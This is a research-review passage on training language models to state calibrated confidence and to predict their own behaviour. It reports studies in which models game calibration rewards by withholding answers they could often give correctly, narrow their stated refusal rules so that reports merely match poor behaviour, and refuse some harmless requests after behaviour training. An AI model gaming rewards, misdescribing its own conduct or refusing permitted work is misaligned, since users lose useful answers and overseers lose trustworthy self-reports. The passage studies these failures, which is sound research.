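Tan, Lin and colleagues showed in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (July 2026) that models do game such rewards on ordinary datasets. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with different rewards on several question datasets, including a version of HotpotQA with two source paragraphs removed at random, so that some questions lacked the evidence needed to answer them. The table shows accuracy after training.

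| Reward | Can a model gain by answering wrongly? | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | No | 63% | 43% | 21% | 53% |
| Brier penalty only | Yes | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Correctness and logarithmic penalty | Yes | 20% | 6% | 2% | 0% |
| Correctness and doubled Brier penalty | Yes | 53% | 23% | 10% | 0% |
| Correctness and Brier penalty | No | 63% | 42% | 20% | 51% |

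Doubling the Brier penalty changes the expected reward to p − 2p(1 − p), which is positive only if p is above 0.5. A model should therefore give up mainly on hard questions. The trained model did so, losing about a sixth of its correct answers on easy HotpotQA questions and more than half on hard ones. It sometimes wrote "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

The model declines questions that it would have answered correctly 40% of the time. If it had answered them and stated 40% confidence, the user would have had an answer and a warning that it was probably wrong.

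Models don't always game a reward that allows it. On BigMath, another maths collection, the doubled Brier penalty left accuracy almost unchanged, and Tan and colleagues don't yet know exactly when models start to game. They note that Damani and colleagues had tried gameable rewards without showing any gaming on practical datasets. A training run without gaming is therefore weak evidence that a reward is safe.

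#### Rewards that can't be gamed

Tan and colleagues set three conditions for a safe reward. First, higher stated confidence must increase the reward for a correct answer and reduce it for a wrong one. Second, stating the true chance of being correct must give the highest expected reward. Third, that highest expected reward must rise with the chance of being correct, so that the model gains by giving its best answer.

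They show that all such rewards can be built from a kind of exam that Kalai and colleagues proposed. In an exam with threshold t, a correct answer earns 1 point, a blank earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so answering has the same expected score as leaving a blank when the chance of being right is 75%.

Stated confidence can be scored as if the model sat many exams with different thresholds. A model that states 60% answers in every exam with a threshold below 0.6 and leaves the others blank, and its reward is its weighted total over all the exams. If the thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a correct answer with confidence c earns c and a wrong one earns c + ln(1 − c). If the weights shrink steadily as the thresholds rise, the total is the point for correctness minus the Brier penalty. Every safe reward has this form, apart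 from fixed amounts added for correct and wrong answers.

The weights also affect whether a model tends to overstate or understate its confidence. Putting more weight on strict exams penalizes overstatement more than understatement. In the experiments, models generally became less overconfident as this weight increased. The exception was Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, where many answers were in an invalid format.

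Training can still go badly after the incentive to answer wrongly is removed. Qwen2.5-3B answered only 33% of easy DeepMath questions correctly when trained with the evenly spread exams, compared with 53% when trained with the correctness reward. The logarithmic rule, however, can work in practice if developers scale it down and keep confidence slightly away from 0 and 1. A scaled-down version left accuracy about as high as the correctness reward did.

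### Four ways to train stated confidence

Damani and colleagues train a model with a reward that combines a point for correctness with a Brier penalty, a method they call "reinforcement learning with calibration rewards" (RLCR). The model writes its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and a confidence from 0 to 1. They trained it on 20,000 HotpotQA questions and removed one or both of the paragraphs containing the answer from two-thirds of them, so the model saw many questions on which it should have been unsure. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward and also uses the model's stated confidence in its reasoning.

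*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) treats a rating as a bet, with the logarithmic rule setting the gains and losses. Raising a rating from 80% to 90% gains 0.12 if the answer is right and loses 0.69 if it is wrong, so the higher rating has a better expected reward only if the chance of being right is above about 85%. A model could game this reward by choosing its answers to suit it, so the method has the model answer first, then holds that answer fixed and trains only the rating.

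*ConfTuner.* Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, use the Brier rule without reinforcement learning. They read the probability that the model gives to each possible rating, such as every whole percentage from 0 to 100, and train it to reduce

sum over all ratings of (probability of the rating) × (outcome − rating)²,

where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They prove that the expected loss is smallest when the model puts all its probability on the rating closest to its true chance of being right. A rating that is right only on average isn't enough. For an answer with a 70% chance, a model that wavers evenly between 50% and 90% has an expected loss of 0.25, compared with 0.21 for one that always says 70%. Because each example trains all the ratings at once, 2,000 questions with one answer each were enough, and training took four minutes on four graphics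 processors.

Steyvers and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of good ratings. For single questions, they sampled several answers, measured how many agreed with the most common one, and looked up how often answers with that level of agreement were correct. They used this accuracy, with a little added noise, as the target rating. For paired questions, the model learned to pick the question with the higher agreement.

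The table shows results before and after training. For RLCR, "before" means the same model trained only for correctness. For the other methods, it means the model without confidence training. Figures that cover several collections are simple averages.

| Method and model | Test questions | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR, Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA (trained) | 0.37 → 0.03 | 0.50 → 0.69 | 63.0% → 62.1% |
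| | Six new collections | 0.46 → 0.21 | 0.50 → 0.68 | 53.9% → 56.2% |
| Betting game, Llama 3 8B | Trivia (trained) | 0.35 → 0.02 | 0.59 → 0.86 | 63.1% → 63.1% |
| | Medical exam (new) | 0.45 → 0.11 | 0.51 → 0.66 | 50.7% → 51.6% |
| | Everyday reasoning (new) | 0.28 → 0.29 | 0.54 → 0.64 | 68.6% → 71.6% |
| ConfTuner, Llama 3.1 8B | HotpotQA (trained) | 0.48 → 0.04 | 0.69 → 0.74 | 36.2% → 33.2% |
| | Four new collections | 0.23 → 0.13 | 0.57 → 0.66 | 65.6% → 63.6% |
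| Single questions, GPT-4.1-mini | Three trained collections | 0.59 → 0.06 | 0.60 → 0.77 | About the same |
| | Three new collections | 0.22 → 0.19 | 0.65 → 0.70 | About the same |
| Paired questions, GPT-4.1-mini | Three new collections | 0.22 → 0.22 | 0.65 → 0.63 | About the same |
| Single and paired, GPT-4.1-mini | Three new collections | 0.22 → 0.14 | 0.65 → 0.74 | About the same |

Every method except training on paired questions alone improved both calibration and ordering on average. The gains in calibration were much smaller on unfamiliar material. On new collections, RLCR still had an ECE of 0.21, which means its ratings were typically about 21 points off. On everyday reasoning, the betting game improved the order of the ratings but not their calibration.

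Accuracy hardly changed, except with ConfTuner. Llama lost about two points on average, while Qwen and Ministral lost less than one. Some drops on individual tests were larger, such as Ministral's fall from 67.7% to 62.0% on a test of implicit reasoning.

#### How much of the gain comes from the reward?

RLCR differs from ordinary training in its reward and in the written analysis of uncertainty, so Damani and colleagues tested the two separately on HotpotQA. Asking the correctness-trained model for an analysis reduced its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. Dropping the analysis from the RLCR model raised its ECE from 0.03 to 0.09 but cut the length of its output by more than half. Most of the improvement in calibration therefore comes from the reward.

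As an alternative to RLCR, Damani and colleagues trained a separate classifier, a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B, to judge the answers of the correctness-trained model. On HotpotQA it did nearly as well as RLCR, with an ECE of 0.07 and an AUROC of 0.66. On the new collections, its AUROC was only 0.58, compared with 0.68 for RLCR. When they trained on maths, the classifier had a higher AUROC than RLCR on maths questions (0.78 against 0.67), but both had an ECE of 0.10.

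RLCR matched the classifier's AUROC on maths only after a short warm-up, in which the model learned from 500 analyses written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. But the warm-up reduced accuracy on other subjects from 50.9% to 43.8%.

The RLCR ratings can also be inconsistent with one another. If a question has only one correct answer, a model's confidence in its different possible answers should total no more than 100%. The totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA but often higher on unfamiliar questions. RLCR came much closer to the ideal than correctness training did.

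#### Breaking up the favourite numbers

Confidence training also makes models use more of the scale. Llama 3 8B mostly rated its answers 8 or higher out of 10 before the betting game, and used a much wider range afterwards. Steyvers and colleagues found that ratings clustered around 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95 before training and varied more after it. *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (2026) describes the same change in a model trained to predict its confidence partway through its reasoning, while its accuracy stayed about the same.

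As with pairwise comparisons, part of the gain in ordering may simply come from breaking ties between answers that the model used to give the same default confidence score.

A model's confidence can also rank its answers well without being well calibrated. After the betting game, Qwen2.5-3B had an AUROC of 0.91, the highest of any model in the study, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was still 0.15.

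#### Rating one answer and comparing two

Steyvers and colleagues found that training a model to rate its confidence in single answers didn't reliably help it choose which of two answers it was surer of, or vice versa, though a model that knows how sure it is of each answer should be able to do both. Training on paired choices did not improve GPT-4.1-mini's single ratings on any of the three new collections, except for a lower ECE on legal questions. Training on single ratings clearly improved its paired choices on only one of the three, a set of medical questions.

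Training on both single ratings and paired choices gave the best single ratings. It also improved GPT-4.1-mini's paired choices, but Llama 3.1 70B made slightly worse paired choices than it did after training on pairs alone. The two tasks may use the same information inside the network, but a model apparently has to learn separately how to use it for each.

Confidence training carries over more easily from numbers to words than from single ratings to comparisons. Li and colleagues trained Llama with ConfTuner on percentages, then asked it for "high", "medium" or "low" confidence. Its average AUROC was 0.65, compared with 0.57 for Llama without this training. Single ratings in numbers and in words seem to have more in common than single ratings and comparisons.

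### What the models learn

Models trained on example ratings can learn the errors in the examples. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) compared versions of Qwen3-14B trained on confidence ratings from different sources, including a probe and the share of sampled answers that agreed (the agreement rate). On the 13.4% of questions where the probe's confidence was much higher than the agreement rate, the probe was close to the actual accuracy, while the agreement rate was 38 points too low. The model trained on agreement rates repeated this error.

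Steyvers and colleagues also started from agreement among the model's own answers. On pairs of questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of expert-level questions, training raised the rate at which GPT-4.1-mini picked the question with higher agreement from 57% to 72%. In pairs where it got only one question right, the rate at which it picked that question rose less, from 55% to 64%. The model had learned from the training examples how consistently it answers.

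Training on actual accuracy should avoid this problem, but it does so only in part. In September 2026, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. The models made their predictions before answering and without written reasoning. For each question, the researchers compared the prediction with two quantities:

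- The model's accuracy, which is the probability it gives to the correct option.
- The concentration of its answers, which is 0 if it gives every option the same probability and 1 if it gives all the probability to one option.

These are easy to confuse, because a competent model usually concentrates on the correct option. They come apart when it repeats a mistake. In this invented example, each question has four options:

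| | Probability of the correct option | Probability of the favourite wrong option | Accuracy | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the answer | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Has no idea | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Believes something false | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.88 |

A model that bases its confidence on how concentrated its answers are will correctly report doubt in the second case, but it will be as confident in its false belief as in what it knows.

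Yax and colleagues found a similar pattern on questions unlike the training questions. After medical training, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions for new medical topics correlated at 0.94 with concentration and 0.81 with accuracy. It greatly overestimated its accuracy on many questions it reliably got wrong. It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of pure guessing, although its actual accuracy was lower on many questions.

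On arithmetic, by contrast, the same model's predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with concentration (0.84). The arithmetic test questions were new but closely resembled the training questions. When models trained on arithmetic rated science or medical questions, their predictions again tracked concentration.

Across all the question collections, predictions were closer to accuracy for questions that resembled the training data and closer to concentration for those that didn't. The models learned to follow concentration early in training and accuracy only later. Yax and colleagues compare tracking accuracy to what an outside observer could learn from a model's past results. If a model has often failed at long multiplications, it can predict failure on the next one without noticing anything wrong with its answer. Concentration is available for any question, even on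 subjects where the model has no record of its results.

The correlation between the models' confidence and their accuracy still rose from 0.04 before training to 0.73 on new topics afterwards. This comparison slightly overstates the improvement, because the researchers asked for a written number before training but read the prediction from a probe afterwards. A model might not state the same confidence in words.

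The study also covers only fairly small models answering from memory. Written reasoning could expose some false beliefs, for instance when two steps contradict each other, so RLCR might catch errors that these models missed. Nobody has yet run the same comparison on RLCR. Until someone does, it is reasonable to expect confidence training to help most with answers that change from one attempt to the next, and least with misconceptions the model repeats every time.

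#### Learning to judge answers in general

A model can also learn to rate answers without learning anything about itself. Li and colleagues used ConfTuner to train Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model than GPT-4o, to rate GPT-4o's answers. Averaged over five datasets, its ratings were better calibrated than GPT-4o's ratings of its own answers (ECE of 0.10 versus 0.16) and better at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC of 0.63 versus 0.59).

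Llama had been trained to rate answers and GPT-4o, as far as the comparison goes, had not, so the result doesn't mean that Llama had better access to GPT-4o's doubts. The result does mean that a gain from confidence training isn't enough to demonstrate self-knowledge. A fair test would give both models the same training and then compare their ratings of the same answers.

### Can learning to judge an ability damage it?

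Training a model to assess its own ability could also change that ability. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (June 2026) tested this in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, using six open models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights. Before attempting a maths or science question, a model had to choose whether to solve it or hand it to a stronger system.

This is a yes-or-no judgement, so the study can't measure the calibration of graded confidence. The researchers sampled five answers to each question to determine whether the model should attempt it. In maths, it should if at least one answer was correct. In science, where lucky guesses are more likely, three had to be correct. They sampled again after training to judge each model by what it could do then.

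| Training | Maths ability kept | Science ability kept |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the correct choice alone | 34% | 20% |
| Reinforcement learning, with a reward for the correct choice | 101% | 102% |

Fine-tuning on the choice alone severely damaged the models' abilities on average, but the effect varied widely. Qwen3-8B kept 89% of its maths ability, while OLMo2-7B kept only 2%. Adding written reasons to the training examples reduced the damage, and models then kept between 83% and 91% of their ability on average.

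The damage also makes the self-assessment less accurate, because the training labels describe what the model could solve at the start. If the model then loses most of its ability, it may still output "I can solve this" for questions that have become too hard for it. Yang and colleagues saw this in Qwen3-4B, which fitted the original labels increasingly well while its science ability declined.

When the researchers mixed ordinary maths problems into the fine-tuning data, Qwen3-4B kept all its maths ability. Reinforcement learning still gave better judgements, scoring 0.85 against 0.75 for the mixed training, on a scale where 1 means that every choice was correct. Accuracy also stayed the same when Steyvers and colleagues fine-tuned models, perhaps because their training examples included the model's most common answer as well as its confidence.

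#### Difficulty for everyone, or for this model?

The trained models could have learned only which questions are hard for AI systems in general. To check, Yang and colleagues gave 722 programming problems to the models trained by reinforcement learning, which hadn't been trained on this type of task. They compared each model's choices with its own success rate and with that of an unrelated model, OLMoE.

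After controlling for OLMoE's success rate, the trained model's choices still had a correlation of 0.22 to 0.32 with its own success rate. Their correlation with OLMoE's success rate, after controlling for the trained model's own, was only 0.04 to 0.09. The choices also beat a rule that handed over the problems OLMoE failed most often, even though that rule used 32 attempts at each problem and the trained model was given only the problem.

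This is better evidence of self-knowledge than an improvement in confidence alone, but the comparison with OLMoE is a weak test. OLMoE comes from a different family, and its failures may be a poor guide to what is difficult for Qwen models. Comparison with a similar Qwen model would be a stricter test.

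## Can models be trained to rate their own behaviour accurately?

Training can make models better at predicting their own behaviour, but so far the improvements are large only where the test closely resembles the training. This training is also harder to set up than training models to state their confidence accurately, where a developer can use an answer key. One model might give in to pushback 10% of the time and another 60%, so the developer has to measure the correct rating on the model being trained, usually over many sampled conversations. Training then changes the weights that produce the behaviour, so a rating that was correct at the start may be wrong by the end.

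Researchers have tried three training signals:

| Training signal | Where the correct rating comes from | What training is meant to change |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of correct reports | Preferences that the researchers planted | The report |
| Reward for predicting measured behaviour | Samples from the model before training | The report |
| Reward for agreement between report and behaviour | Samples from the model during training | The report, the behaviour or both |

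### Examples of correct reports

Plunkett and colleagues took the GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini models in which they had planted preferences for 100 invented agents and fine-tuned them again, this time on correct reports of those preferences. Each example asked the model how heavily it was weighting five attributes when acting as one of the agents, and gave the planted weights as the answer. They used only 50 examples, one for each of 50 agents, and tested the models on the other 50 agents. Then they swapped the halves and averaged the results.

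In a further experiment, the models were trained on reports for all 100 agents and tested on 100 new agents for which no preferences had been planted. The table shows the correlation between the weights the models reported and the weights they used.

| Preferences | Model | Before training on reports | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Planted | GPT-4o-mini | 0.50 | 0.75 |
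| Not planted | GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Not planted | GPT-4o-mini | 0.40 | 0.70 |

The planted weights were random, so the examples for one half of the agents contained no information about the second half. The models must already have learned something about the second half's weights from the earlier training on choices, and 50 examples were enough to make their reports reflect it better.

Plunkett and colleagues deliberately used training answers that were slightly wrong, giving the planted weights rather than the somewhat different ones the models had learned to use. The differences probably reflect common sense, such as a preference for large condos, and they didn't want the training to succeed merely by teaching the models to report common sense. Even a model that reported the planted weights perfectly would have a correlation of only 0.84 (GPT-4o) or 0.87 (GPT-4o-mini) with the weights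 it used, so 0.74 and 0.75 are closer to the best possible result than they look.

The improvement on preferences that nobody planted matters more in practice, because developers mostly want to know about habits they didn't plant. But part of that improvement could come from the model understanding the scale better. A weight of −80 for noise means a strong preference for quiet, but an untrained model might answer +80 because noise matters a lot to its choice. A few dozen examples with negative weights could correct this mistake, which would raise the correlation for every agent. All the tests also involved choices between two options with five attributes, so they don't show whether the same training would improve a model's estimate of how often it refuses requests.

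### Rewards for predicting measured behaviour

Zeng and colleagues trained models on ordinary behaviour, which they had to measure first. They produced the training data in four steps:

1. They collected about 100 public datasets of single questions, leaving out the four that their benchmark uses.
2. A helper model proposed an edit to a question, intended either to change the tested model's answer or to leave it unchanged.
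3. The tested model answered the original and the edited question several times, and the label recorded whether its usual answer had changed.
4. If an edit didn't have the intended effect, the helper model revised it until it did or gave up on the question.

The revisions help produce enough cases where the answer changes and enough where it doesn't. For Llama 3.1 8B, the final split was 42.5% to 57.5%, so a model couldn't do well by always predicting "no change". The same records supplied training questions for the other tasks in the benchmark, with 1,088 to 1,275 examples per task for Llama. The researchers repeated the whole procedure for each model, because an edit that changes Llama's answer may not change Qwen's.

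They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward equal to the benchmark's score from 0 to 1, plus 0.5 if the answer was in the required format. When the model estimates a rate, the score is 1 minus the squared error. If a model always does something but estimates the rate at 30%, its reward is 0.5 + 1 − 0.7² = 1.01, compared with 1.5 for the correct estimate.

Training on all the tasks together improved the average skill of three models (their gain over a dummy predictor):

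| Model | Skill before | Skill after | Share of the score gain due to better answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.007 | 0.092 | 45% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.108 | 0.120 | 88% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.080 | 0.127 | 38% |

The last column separates better predictions from better formatting. An answer that the scoring program can't read gets 0, so the raw score is the share of readable answers times their average quality. Suppose training raises the readable share from 60% to 100% and the quality from 0.8 to 0.9. The score rises from 0.48 to 0.90, but better quality accounts for only about 0.08 of that 0.42 gain. In the real runs, some models reasoned until they ran out of space and never answered before training, which mostly fixed this. More than half of the gain for Llama and GPT-OSS came from better formatting. Qwen's gain was small and came mostly from better predictions.

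#### Results for numerical ratings

The average skill covers nine tasks, including writing out a full answer and proposing an edit. Only four tasks ask for a number, and the results for these are much less impressive. Each cell shows skill before and after training on all the tasks:

| What the model rates | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that an edit changes its answer | −0.110 → −0.015 | −0.069 → −0.073 | −0.048 → −0.040 |
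| Chance that it answers correctly | −0.048 → 0.026 | −0.028 → −0.003 | 0.012 → −0.044 |
| Confidence it stated earlier | −0.261 → −0.097 | −0.081 → −0.056 | −0.222 → −0.034 |
| How often a feature appears in its output | −0.116 → −0.006 | 0.050 → 0.056 | −0.103 → −0.037 |

Ten of the twelve skill scores improved, but only two ended up above zero. In the other ten cases, a constant rating equal to the model's own average would still have been more accurate than the trained model's ratings. Even where skill is negative, the ratings may still be in a useful order.

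Training on a single task sometimes helped with others, but not predictably. Llama was better at picking the edit most likely to change its answer after training to identify which part of a prompt affected its answer most (skill of 0.148) than after training on the edit task itself (0.068). Training Qwen only to recall its stated confidence lowered its average skill from 0.108 to 0.070.

Zeng and colleagues also trained models on long conversations with simulated users and tools. Each model had to predict how a judge would score its behaviour, from 1 to 10, after a change partway through the conversation. This training improved average skill on the ordinary benchmark for Llama and GPT-OSS but reduced it for Qwen.

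#### Rewards compared with examples

Zeng and colleagues compared the two methods by training models only to predict how likely an edit was to change their answer. The table shows average skill over all nine tasks.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.007 | 0.108 |
| Fine-tuning on examples | −0.069 | −0.019 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | −0.110 | 0.104 |
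| Reinforcement learning alone | 0.070 | 0.129 |

On the trained task, fine-tuning worked about as well as reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned Llama separated edits that changed its answer from those that didn't with an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.70 after reinforcement learning. On the other tasks, it often produced gibberish that scored 0. It had lost the ability to answer in other formats, so these scores are little evidence of whether it knew its own behaviour. Plunkett and colleagues used the same question format in training and testing, so their tests wouldn't have revealed this kind of damage.

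The content of the examples also mattered. The best ones for Llama contained its actual answers to both versions of the question, followed by the probability. Examples with only the probability gave an AUROC of 0.71. Adding a plausible explanation by Claude Haiku 4.5 of why the answer changed lowered the AUROC to 0.67.

### Rewards for agreement between report and behaviour

Both methods so far need labels prepared in advance. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) instead had a model produce a report and a behaviour in separate conversations and rewarded it when the two agreed. In an earlier position paper, Pres and colleagues described confidence training as a special case of this idea, in which the report is a probability and the behaviour is a set of answers to the same question. Confidence training also needs an answer key, but researchers don't need one to count how often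 a model does something.

#### The biased coins

Their most informative test for self-ratings used 100 named coins, each with its own chance of landing heads, from 10% to 90%. Pres and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to imitate all of them. When a prompt asked for 100 flips of a certain coin, the model learned to write a sequence of heads and tails with about the right proportions. The coins fell into three groups:

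| Coins | Training on flips | Training on the stated chance of heads |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Yes | Yes, with the correct answer |
| 40 | Yes | Only through the reward for agreement |
| 10 held out | Yes | None |

From the first 50 coins, the model learned to state a chance of heads as a short computer program. It had learned to produce flips of the other 50, but had never seen their chances of heads written down.

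In the consistency training, the model wrote ten candidate programs for one of the 40 coins and, separately, a sequence of flips. Each candidate earned

(heads × ln(stated chance) + tails × ln(1 − stated chance)) / number of flips.

This is the logarithmic scoring rule, averaged over the flips. If the model's sequence has 70 heads and 30 tails, a stated chance of heads of 0.7 scores −0.61, 0.5 scores −0.69 and 0.9 scores −0.76. Training made the higher-scoring programs more probable. The reward did not depend on the true chances of the 40 coins.

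Pres and colleagues measured the results with R² around the line "rating = rate". They also trained a comparison model on the correct chances of the first 90 coins.

| Coins | Stated chance compared with | Before | After consistency training | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 training coins | The model's own flips | −0.23 | 0.65 | |
| 40 training coins | The true chance | −0.40 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
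| 10 held-out coins | The model's own flips | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| 10 held-out coins | The true chance | | 0.63 | 0.69 |

The held-out coins are the better test, because the model received no reward for describing them. Their chances of landing heads were evenly spaced between 10% and 90%, so an R² of 0.64 means a typical error of roughly 15 percentage points, down from about 22. Always guessing 50% would give an error of about 26 points. The ratings became much more useful, but a coin rated at 60% could easily land heads 45% of the time.

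Ten coins is also a very small sample. Before the consistency training, the model had received the same kind of training on the 40 coins as on the 10, yet the R² was −0.23 for one group and 0.24 for the other. The wider spread of the held-out coins explains part of that gap, but comparisons between small groups of coins still need caution. The near-tie with the comparison model is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that rewarding agreement works as well as giving the correct answers.

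#### Changing the report or the behaviour

If a model is rewarded when its self-report agrees with its behaviour, it can earn more reward by changing either one. For example, a model that says it refuses discriminatory requests but complies with one could start refusing them or stop saying that it refuses them.

Pres and colleagues control which of these happens by choosing what to compare. To train the report, they hold one behaviour fixed, score several reports against it and make the best ones more probable. To train the behaviour, they hold one report fixed and score several behaviours against it. They can also do both at once, with a setting λ for the balance:

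total loss = λ × behaviour loss + (1 − λ) × report loss.

When λ is 0, training targets only the report, and when λ is 1, it targets only the behaviour. But the two share the same weights, so training one can still shift the other. In the coin experiment, Pres and colleagues therefore added a penalty that kept the model close to flips it had produced before the consistency training.

The coin reward would fail badly if it were used to train the flips. For a coin with a stated 0.7 chance of heads, a sequence of 100 flips with 70 heads earns −0.61, but a sequence of 100 heads earns ln(0.7) = −0.36, so the model would learn to write only heads. If it could then change the report too, it would state a 100% chance of heads and earn 0, the highest possible reward. The report would then be perfectly accurate about the model's flips, but those flips would no longer match the original coin.

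A second experiment used written rules about refusals instead of ratings, and shows how the choice of λ affects a more realistic behaviour. Llama 3.1 8B described in two or three sentences how it handles a category of requests, and eight copies of the original model with different ethical instructions judged whether its replies followed that rule. For the test, Gemini 2.5 Flash read a stated rule and wrote new requests that the rule clearly forbade. The untrained model refused 36% of these, compared with 92% after training on reports and 62% after training on behaviour. Training on behaviour had the larger effect on safety, cutting the success rate of a standard set of harmful requests from 15% to 0.5%, but the model then also refused 10% of harmless requests.

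One request in the style of the training data was to identify university applicants from minority backgrounds who might struggle with "traditional values". The untrained model stated a rule against promoting discrimination but offered to help. It refused after being trained on behaviour. When trained on reports instead, it still offered to help, and its stated rule now covered only things like instructions for suicide and recipes for explosives. The new rule was consistent with the reply because it prohibited less. Better agreement between a model's description and its behaviour therefore does not show that the behaviour has improved.

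A model's description of itself can also agree with its behaviour without being informative. Without safeguards, the models tended to describe every rule as "be safe", which is compatible with almost any reply. Pres and colleagues therefore asked for specific criteria and used several judges. When they trained behaviour, they also added a reward for engaging with requests, because a model that says it refuses everything and then does so is consistent. A numerical rating is harder to make vague, but a model could still reach agreement by behaving the same way in every situation.

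### A moving target

Blandfort and Pawar measured how much a model's behaviour changes when a developer trains only its reports about that behaviour. They used questions in 151 categories, each covering one kind of behaviour. Some questions were worded so that "yes" affirmed the behaviour, and others so that "no" did. The researchers measured how much more often a model affirmed the behaviour when the affirming answer was "yes". They chose this gap because it varies between models much more than overall agreement does, so general knowledge of AI systems doesn't help much in predicting it.

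They then fine-tuned each of four models on its own records. Each training example contained several questions of one kind, followed by the question "Out of 100 questions like these, in how many would you answer Yes?" The correct answer was the number measured before training. After training, the researchers measured the behaviour again on 40 held-out categories. The first three columns of figures show correlations between the gaps implied by the models' predictions and the measured gaps.

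| Model | Before training | After training, with old behaviour | After training, with new behaviour | Average change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.17 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.04 |

All four models improved. The problem is clearest in Qwen, whose predictions fitted its behaviour before training better than its behaviour afterwards, so it had partly learned to describe how it used to behave. Blandfort and Pawar say the same of Llama, whose behaviour changed most, but the figures show that its predictions fitted its new behaviour better. Training may have moved Llama's behaviour closer to its reports, though nobody has tested that explanation.

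These correlations don't show whether the predictions are still the right size. A developer who needs calibrated ratings has to measure the behaviour again after training, even if the ratings seem to be in the right order.

#### Gains stay close to the training material

The same training did little to improve predictions of the nine behaviours in Blandfort and Pawar's main study. The clearest gain was in Gemma's predictions of how it treats demographic groups, where the correlation rose from 0.00 to 0.41. But training also made Gemma more typical, which raised the correlation between other models' average behaviour and Gemma's by 0.12. Subtracting this leaves a gain of 0.29 that may reflect knowledge of Gemma in particular. Predictions of exam accuracy and of giving in to pushback did not improve consistently across the models.

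Training on single prompts, as in *Looking Inward*, produced gains that were just as narrow. Blandfort and Pawar trained models on 30,000 questions about a property of their next answer, such as its second word. Accuracy on new questions of this type rose from 45.8% to 73.6% for Llama and from 34.2% to 70.2% for Qwen3 30B. But the average correlation between forecast and actual rates hardly changed for Llama (0.18 to 0.19) and rose only slightly for Qwen (0.13 to 0.20). Being able to predict its next answer evidently doesn't enable a model to summarise its behaviour across many situations.

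#### Does it help to measure again during training?

If stale labels are the problem, measuring the behaviour again during training should help. Zeng and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with the question about edits. At regular intervals, they took 100 or 1,000 training examples, had the current version of the model answer them again and replaced any labels that had changed.

Refreshing the labels made no significant difference to fine-tuning on examples. With the best type of example, AUROC was 0.731 with the original labels and 0.718 to 0.725 with refreshed ones. In reinforcement learning, refreshing the labels lowered AUROC from 0.70 to between 0.51 and 0.67, with larger drops when the researchers refreshed more examples at a time. Zeng and colleagues conclude that small adapters change behaviour too little for refreshing to be worthwhile.

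This seems to contradict Blandfort and Pawar, who also trained adapters, but the studies measured different things. Changing the numbers in a sum changes the answer both before and after training, so labels of this kind should be fairly stable. Training probably changes the tendency to answer "yes" more easily, especially when the training examples are about saying yes. The amount of change also varied between Blandfort and Pawar's models, and Gemma and DeepSeek hardly changed.

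The test of refreshed labels is also an indirect check for drift. Each refresh covered at most 1,000 of roughly 17,000 training examples, so most labels stayed the same. New labels based on a few samples are also noisy, and changing the targets during reinforcement learning could do more harm than the fresher information does good. The lack of improvement therefore doesn't show that the behaviour stayed the same. Pres and colleagues avoid old labels by sampling the model's behaviour afresh at every training step.

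### Can another model do it better?

A model that has learned to predict its own behaviour may have learned about itself or about models in general. To find out which, Zeng and colleagues asked trained models to predict each other's behaviour on the question about edits, much as *Looking Inward* did.

As mentioned earlier, Qwen3 8B predicted Llama 3.1 8B's behaviour better than Llama did. In a second pair, each model was better at predicting itself:

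| Model making the prediction | Skill at predicting Qwen3 8B | Skill at predicting GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.129 | 0.085 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.067 | 0.125 |

Differences in ability may explain why the two pairs gave different results. Before training, Llama had an average skill of about zero, far below Qwen's, whereas Qwen and GPT-OSS started at similar levels. An advantage from self-knowledge could appear between two equally able models and disappear when one is much better at the task.

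At least some of the improvement probably comes from learning to judge how edits affect language models in general. If a remark in a maths problem contains a misleading number, any capable reader can estimate the risk that a model will use it. This fits Blandfort and Pawar's finding that untrained models describe themselves about as well as they describe AI systems in general. It would be useful to make the same comparison for planted preferences and biased coins, by training a second model on the same choices or flips and asking it to report them.

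A developer who only wants good forecasts will care more about the size of the improvement than its source. Qwen's success in predicting Llama's behaviour suggests that training a stronger model on a weaker model's record can work better than training the weaker model to describe itself. Training the stronger model also leaves the weaker one unchanged, so the behaviour being predicted does not shift.
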